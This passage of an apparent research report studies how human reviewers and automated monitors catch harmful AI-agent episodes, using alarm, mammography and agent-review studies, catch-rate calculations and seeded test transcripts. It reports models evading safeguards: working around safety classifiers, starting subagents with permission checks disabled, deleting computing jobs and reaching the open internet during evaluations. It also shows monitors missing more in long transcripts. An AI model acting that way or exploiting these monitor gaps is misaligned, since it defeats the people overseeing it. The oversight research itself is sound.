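An ordinary alarm is either on or off, while a graded alarm has two or more levels that indicate how likely the alarm is to be real. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms with only four people, who did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers. They concluded that such alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load.

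Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a larger test with 60 people, who calculated chemical orders while an alarm system checked containers for faults. Half had a single alarm. The other half had the same alerts split into 52 uncertain warnings and 16 alarms, 14 of which were true. In each half, only some participants could check a container themselves.

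| | Single alarm | Uncertain warning | Likely alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on, no checking possible | About two-thirds | 31% | 99% |
| Acted on without checking, checking possible | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Checked first | 92% | 92% | 37% |

Participants with graded alarms completed more orders whether or not they could check the containers. They also made fewer wrong decisions when they couldn't check, but both groups made equally few when they could. Graded alarms would therefore probably save reviewers time rather than improve their accuracy. Checking a container was quick and always gave the right answer, unlike reading a transcript.

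More alert levels did not always help. *Do we really need more stages?* compared four alarm systems, using 60 participants who could not check the alarms. Two systems had a single type of alarm, with either a loose or a strict threshold, and the other two had graded alarms with two or three levels of alert. Participants missed the fewest faults with the strict single alarm, even though it was silent for more of them. They acted on all of its alarms, which were right 69% of the time, but ignored many from the loose system, which were right 43% of the time. With three alert levels, 10 of 14 participants ignored most of the lowest-level warnings.

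If a loose alarm sounds for 90% of faults and people act on 60% of its alarms, they deal with 54% of the faults. If a strict alarm sounds for 75% of faults and people act on all of its alarms, they deal with 75%. The strict alarm loses this advantage if people check every alarm, so this experiment alone is not enough reason for a developer to raise a probe's threshold. Faults were also present in 30% of the experiment's containers, and a probe with a precision of 69% would be exceptional at the company's base rate.

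Graded alarms could still help reviewers decide where to spend their time. Suppose the company's 20 highest-scoring alarms include five of the seven real ones, a precision of 25%, and the other 87 include the remaining two, a precision of 2.3%. Labelling each alarm with its group's precision gives reviewers better information than labelling every alarm "6.5%". But reviewers may then hurry through the lower group and miss the two harmful episodes in it.

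### Risk scores and marks in mammography

Mammography is probably the closest large-scale comparison, because specialists search complicated images for something rare, helped by a score and marks from software. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial reported in full in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every image. According to Lund University, in the AI group a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the image, and the software marked suspicious findings.

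The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years. They correspond roughly to harmful episodes that a review failed to catch.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rates come from HealthDay (2026) and the other figures from epocrates. Sensitivity is the detection rate, and a specificity of 98.5% means a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. In earlier analyses of the trial, radiologists had 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers were detected (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026).

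ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and a difference of 11 is within ordinary chance variation. The trial had set out to show that AI support was no worse than the standard method by this measure, and it did. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, though part of the gain could come from finding slow-growing cancers that would not have appeared within two years.

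These results are encouraging for probe scores because cancer was rare, at roughly 7 or 8 cases per 1,000 women, and readers did not raise more false alarms. But at least one person read every image in the trial, and the score determined how much attention each image received, whereas the company's probe leaves about 99% of episodes unread. The trial is therefore better evidence for using a score to assign second readers than for using one to decide which episodes go unread.

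The company could try giving its 20 highest-scoring alarms a second reading, which would use the three spare readings and displace the 17 lowest-scoring alarms. If each reader misses 30% of real alarms independently, the second readings would catch about 1.05 more harmful episodes a day. Skipping the 17 alarms would miss at most about 0.27 a day, assuming they are no more likely to be real than the rest of the lower group. But the gain could vanish if both readers tend to miss the same episodes.

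MASAI compared two complete ways of working, so it can't show whether the gain came from the marks or the risk score. Marks could also do harm through automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions too easily. *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (2022) found a version of this in a laboratory task, where participants needed less evidence to agree with an alarm system than to disagree with it. This is compatible with the experiments in which people ignored alarms, because the same person can show both tendencies. Dixon and colleagues' students responded slowly to alarms and still accepted a third of the false ones.

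### What readers miss outside the highlight

Highlighting a passage directs the reviewer's attention to it and implies that the other passages need less attention. The image-search experiments can only suggest how much this matters in text, where a reader has to connect passages that may be dozens of steps apart.

The most relevant result comes from *How did I miss that?*, which simulates how radiologists overlook problems they weren't specifically looking for. Observers searched for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in a broader category. When the category targets were rarer, observers missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific targets. When both were equally common, observers missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific ones. The gap closed only when the category targets were four times as common.

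A reviewer who sees a highlighted payment and has a general instruction to report anything else suspicious is in a similar position. The payment is a specific target, while other suspicious actions are rare and broadly defined, so the reviewer could check the payment carefully and overlook a deleted log ten steps later. Replacing the general instruction with a short list of risky actions might help by giving the reviewer more specific things to look for.

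A developer who tests highlighting should count faults inside and outside the marked passages separately. Suppose reviewers without highlights find 60% of the faults in each group. With highlights, they find 90% of the faults inside the marked passages and 40% of those outside. If the probe marks 80% of faults, the overall rate rises from 60% to 80%, even though reviewers find fewer of the faults that the probe missed.

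## How well people judge agent runs, and testing the whole review

The most direct evidence on how well people check agent runs comes from three papers published in 2026. In each, people who use agents looked at an agent's work and decided whether it was right. These people weren't looking for deception or sabotage, and they didn't see probe scores. A brief literature search found no study in which people reviewing agent runs saw such scores. The rest of this section relies on calculations for the invented company and on what AI companies publish about their own reviews.

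### Finding mistakes in a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web, runs code and records its actions in text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Among the attempts that finished, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches, and 10 of 12 price comparisons for an aquarium. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, although the browser showed only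 two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written justification with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. The full record was always available.

| Summary | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
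| Justification with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart mainly showed the process. A safety reviewer could make the same mistake with an agent that hides one bad payment among 49 sensible steps.

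For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that linked the checklist and assumptions to highlighted passages in the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four runs with it and four with the standard display. Half the runs had wrong answers, and participants had about five minutes per run. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

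| | Standard display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all runs | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence out of 7, when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

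The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct verdicts with the new interface were on correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the standard display. The new interface seems to have saved a little time without helping participants find more mistakes, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. With 12 participants, only the effect on confidence is distinguishable from zero, and only barely.

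The researchers placed the highlights and check marks by hand, based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark beside it, which may be why confidence rose. A probe's marks wouldn't depend on the agent's claims, but a long stretch of low scores could similarly reassure a reviewer. Participants could also open a browser and redo the task themselves, which safety reviewers usually can't do, and this may have reduced the difference between the two displays.

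### Where checking breaks down

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed people's checking in more detail. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had warned participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

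Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager can't rely on reviewers' stated confidence to decide which verdicts need a second look.

The researchers also traced how far each participant got:

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
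| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the two remaining defects in other ways. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but a participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

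In most of the cases where participants missed the problem, they checked something but not the right thing. A probe score might help with this by pointing to the passage worth testing. It would have helped less in the five cases where participants had the revealing evidence on the screen but did not see what it meant.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they dealt with the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked and a watch recorded heart and breathing measures, but neither gave a reliable sign of a miss. Some eye-movement measures differed between fixed and missed defects overall, but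 the differences disappeared or reversed among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another.

Skill at the underlying task mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. The beginner group had only six people and the advanced group seven, but the results suggest that a company should choose reviewers who could do the work themselves, such as system administrators for server repairs.

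### Comparing the result with the process

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a graph of the agent's completed work, with nodes for operations and lines showing how data passed between them. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs in 46 sessions. In half the sessions they had a chat window with the request, a progress list and the agent's output. In the other half they could also open the graph.

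Participants reached the right verdict in 7 of 23 sessions with chat alone (30%) and in 15 of 23 with the graph (65%). Every run contained an error, so a participant who called every run faulty would have scored 100%. The result therefore can't show whether the graph made people better at telling good runs from bad ones or only more suspicious.

The graph helped most where the error changed the structure of the run. When articles went to the wrong destinations because of a muddled request, correct verdicts rose from 1 of 6 to 5 of 6. When the agent accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe, they rose only from 2 of 6 to 3 of 6, because the graph contained nothing about geography.

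In another run, the agent was supposed to write a list of books to three spreadsheets but never wrote to the third. Participants could spot this as a missing branch in the graph. Token colouring could not mark the omission directly, because an action the agent never took has no tokens to score. A reviewer looking for omissions, such as a skipped security check, needs to see the original request beside the list of tool calls.

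Participants who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the request, were right in 17 of 23. Participants chose their own methods, so the more careful ones may simply have done more comparing. The results are consistent with the argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that checking outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors.

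All three papers studied users who were checking ordinary mistakes. Most participants judged work soon after it was done. This fits *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which Wu and colleagues cite as finding that software developers do little live monitoring of coding agents and mostly review the work afterwards. But at least half the runs in the controlled experiments were faulty, compared with 6.5% of the company's alarms, and the low-prevalence effect would probably make reviewers miss a larger share of faults. However, a trained reviewer with 15 minutes and an alarm pointing to one step has advantages these participants lacked.

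### Multiplying the stages

A harmful episode reaches a correct verdict only if it survives every stage of the review. The detection rate of the whole review is therefore:

P(probe flags it) × P(filter keeps it, if flagged) × P(reviewer recognises it, if kept)

Suppose the probe flags 70% of harmful episodes, the second-stage filter keeps 90% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of what they receive. The whole review then detects 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.75, or about 47%. For the company's ten harmful episodes a day, the losses are:

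| Stage | Rate | Harmful episodes remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 70% | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Second-stage filter | 90% | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| Reviewer | 75% | 4.7 | 1.6 |

The whole review misses more than half of the harmful episodes, even though no single stage looks especially bad. The 75% detection rate for reviewers is also only an illustration. If reviewers caught 54% of the harmful episodes they read, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants did with wrong answers, the whole review would detect 34%. Loosening the probe's threshold until it flags 95% of harmful episodes would raise the original 47% to 64%, because the filter can screen out the extra false alarms.

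A developer who measures each stage separately and multiplies the average catch rates can get the wrong answer. Suppose half of the harmful episodes are blatant and half are subtle, and the probe and the reviewers each catch all the blatant ones and 40% of the subtle ones. Each averages 70%, so with a perfect filter the product is 49%. The true rate is 58%, because both stages do well on the same episodes. If the reviewers instead caught all the subtle episodes and 40% of the blatant ones, the true rate would be 40%. The developer has to measure each stage on the episodes that the previous stage passed on, or test the whole sequence at once.

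### Testing reviewers with seeded transcripts

A developer can measure how often reviewers catch faults, which ordinary work does not reveal, by seeding their work with transcripts known to contain a fault and counting how many they escalate. Seeding also directly tests whether reviewers recognise harm when they see it, an ability that sampling unflagged episodes relies on.

The number needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. If reviewers recognise a share p of the seeds, a margin of error m at 95% confidence requires roughly:

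n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With p at 75% and five seeds a day for the company's team, this gives:

| Margin of error | Seeds needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 18 | 4 |
| 10 percentage points | 72 | 15 |
| 5 percentage points | 288 | 58 |

These figures are for the team as a whole. Measuring one reviewer to within ten points at one seed a day would take more than three months. Comparing two periods takes even more seeds, and the company would need about 150 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recognition from 75% to 60%.

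Reading five seeds takes 75 minutes of the team's day. The seeds raise the original queue from 107 alarms to 112, two more than the team can read. With the second-stage filter in place, the queue would rise only from 49 to 54, which the team could read in full.

To test the earlier stages as well as the reviewers, the developer has to insert seeds before the probe, not in the reviewers' queue. At the rates above, only 63% of these seeds would reach a reviewer, so getting 72 readings would take about 114 seeds. The probe also needs activations, which a transcript written by a person doesn't have. The developer can produce them by running the model over the text, but the model may represent someone else's words differently from its own. The developer can instead give an agent a secret harmful task, as SHADE-Arena does. The activations then come from the agent's own run, but the probe may react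 to the secret instruction, which a naturally misbehaving agent would not have received.

#### How realistic the seeds have to be

A recognition rate depends on the seeded faults as much as on the reviewers. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. If a company seeded only one of these kinds of fault, it would think its reviewers good or nearly useless depending on which kind it chose. Reporting results separately for each type of fault keeps an average from hiding these differences.

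Transcript length can also affect how much misconduct is caught. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, tests a language model that monitors internal transcripts for misconduct. On one set of 20 difficult cases, the monitor flagged 87%. It flagged 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless transcript were added before each case, and 32% when another 200,000 were added after it. Anthropic considers the last test less like its real system, which checks each transcript many times. On a different set of cases, the monitor flagged 87% whether 200,000 or 400,000 tokens of harmless text came first. These results are for an automated monitor, but people may also miss more in long transcripts, so a developer who tests reviewers by planting short transcripts in a queue of long ones could overestimate their performance.

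Reviewers may also accidentally learn to recognise seeds, for example from invented customers' suspiciously tidy names or from logs that all end at the same hour. To check for this, the developer can add harmless copies to the queue that are identical to the seeds except that they lack the fault. If reviewers escalate the copies more often than ordinary false alarms, they are probably reacting to the artificial style. The developer can also use the copies to measure needless escalations, which Wu and colleagues' design could not measure.

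#### Seeds make harm less rare

Seeding a queue with faulty transcripts makes reviewers see faults more often. Five seeds a day raise the share of real or seeded faults from 6.5% to about 11% in the company's original queue, and from about 17.5% to 25% in the filtered queue. The increase is much larger among randomly chosen unflagged episodes, of which only 0.03% are harmful. Adding one seed to the day's ten readings makes faults about 300 times as common.

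People find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so a test week with many seeds will overstate how well reviewers normally perform. Their detection rate may fall once the seeds are removed, and nobody will have measured the lower rate. If the company instead keeps a small, steady number of seeds in the queue permanently, the measured rate applies to the conditions under which reviewers actually work, and the seeds may help keep them alert.

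There is weak evidence that reminders have to be frequent. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Participants also fixed more silent defects after seeing how their first three solutions had done (51%, compared with 28% before), but everybody received this feedback, so practice may explain the improvement.

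When a reviewer escalates a seed, somebody has to intercept the escalation before it halts a real agent or alerts a security team. The developer should leave seeds out of the probe's training data and out of any count of how many alarms were real. Reviewers should know that seeds exist, but not which transcripts are seeds.

### Two readers and how far they agree

Suppose two people read every alarm, each person escalates 75% of real alarms and 15% of false ones, and their mistakes are independent. The company then has to decide what to do when the two readers disagree.

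| Rule | Real alarms escalated | False alarms escalated |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 75% | 15% |
| Escalate if either of two readers would | 94% | 28% |
| Escalate only if both would | 56% | 2% |
| Let a third reader settle disagreements | 84% | 6% |

Using a third reader beats a single reader on both measures and raises the detection rate of the whole review from 47% to 53%. The filtered queue of 49 episodes would then need about 110 readings a day, which is the team's entire capacity. Even two readings for each of the original 107 alarms would exceed that capacity.

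Readers' mistakes are not independent, because some faults are hard for everyone. Dissanayake and colleagues' easiest and hardest tasks show how much this can matter. If the two tasks were equally common, one person would fix about 42% of the defects. Treating all misses as independent gives 66% for two people. Calculating each task separately gives two people 94% on the easy one and 15% on the hard one, an average of 55%. Two readers with different skills, such as a programmer and a fraud investigator, might miss fewer of the same faults. The second reader should give a verdict before seeing the first reader's.

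Double reading shows how consistent reviewers are, but plain percentages make them look more consistent than they are when most alarms are false. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 alarms. Both escalate 3, each escalates 7 others that the second reviewer dismisses, and both dismiss 83. They agree on 86% of the alarms, yet on only 3 of the 17 that either of them thought worth escalating. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

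κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer escalates 10%, so they would agree by chance 0.1² + 0.9², or 82%, of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For comparison, two researchers in Dissanayake et al. agreed 75% of the time when sorting participants' actions into categories, with a weighted kappa of 0.63.

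High agreement doesn't mean reviewers are right, since two people who dismiss everything agree perfectly. In one part of *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026), two people judged 13 outputs from AI agents and a third settled their disagreements, apparently in six cases. The paper calls its results counts of agreement because it had no answer key apart from human judgement. Seeded transcripts provide such a key, so a company that gives both readers the same seeds can measure their accuracy and how often they miss the same fault.

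### What AI companies publish about their reviews

In its assessment of offline monitoring, GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's system works from what the two companies publish. It is not aware of any other company that has published anything about offline monitoring. Both companies test theirs with synthetic attacks, which are seeded transcripts inserted before the automated monitors. GovAI recommends that companies:

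1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
2. report what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human reviewers
3. report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate
4. report how much time passes between an attack and its detection
5. make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they stand for

An outsider could calculate the product above from the second and third figures, and the fifth recommendation determines whether the result is meaningful. The first figure is another factor in that product, because unmonitored episodes raise no alarms for reviewers to see. If the company's probe ran on only half of its episodes, the review's detection rate would fall from 47% to 24%.

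Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, from April 2026, describes two automated monitors of internal agent use. One read only the model's output and covered all extended reasoning from the most common agent tools. The other also read the input. It checked everything the first monitor flagged, a quarter of the exchanges from those tools in which the agent took an action, and only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company later extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

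For the monitor that also reads the input, a second stage discards 95% of the flags and sends around 30 summaries a week to a researcher. Researchers read roughly 50 agent runs each week. At the invented company's rate of 15 minutes per run, this would take 12.5 hours, less than half the time the company's five reviewers spend reviewing in a day. Anthropic's description of the pipeline does not include how long researchers spend on a run or how soon after the event they read it.

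Anthropic has published one small result of the kind GovAI calls for in its second recommendation. It inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. Anthropic did not run the same test on flags from the output-only monitor, and it regularly changes the second stage's filters without measuring how many real cases the changes cause it to miss.

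The second stage also failed to pass on two real incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the monitor had flagged the exchanges. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focuses on the most dangerous kinds of misconduct. The pipeline did surface several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

Anthropic's two-stage scan of 481 million transcripts, described earlier, provided a second test on known cases. It found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about, in which models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations. Even if the incidents were independent, finding four out of four would be compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. The incidents were also rather alike, since the same partner built the evaluations in which all four occurred.

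Real cases are too rare to replace seeds. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting subagents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single model response, so it is closer to a step than to an episode. At the invented company, the same rate would mean fewer than 50 of the day's 500,000 steps, and it includes only the cases that the monitoring caught.
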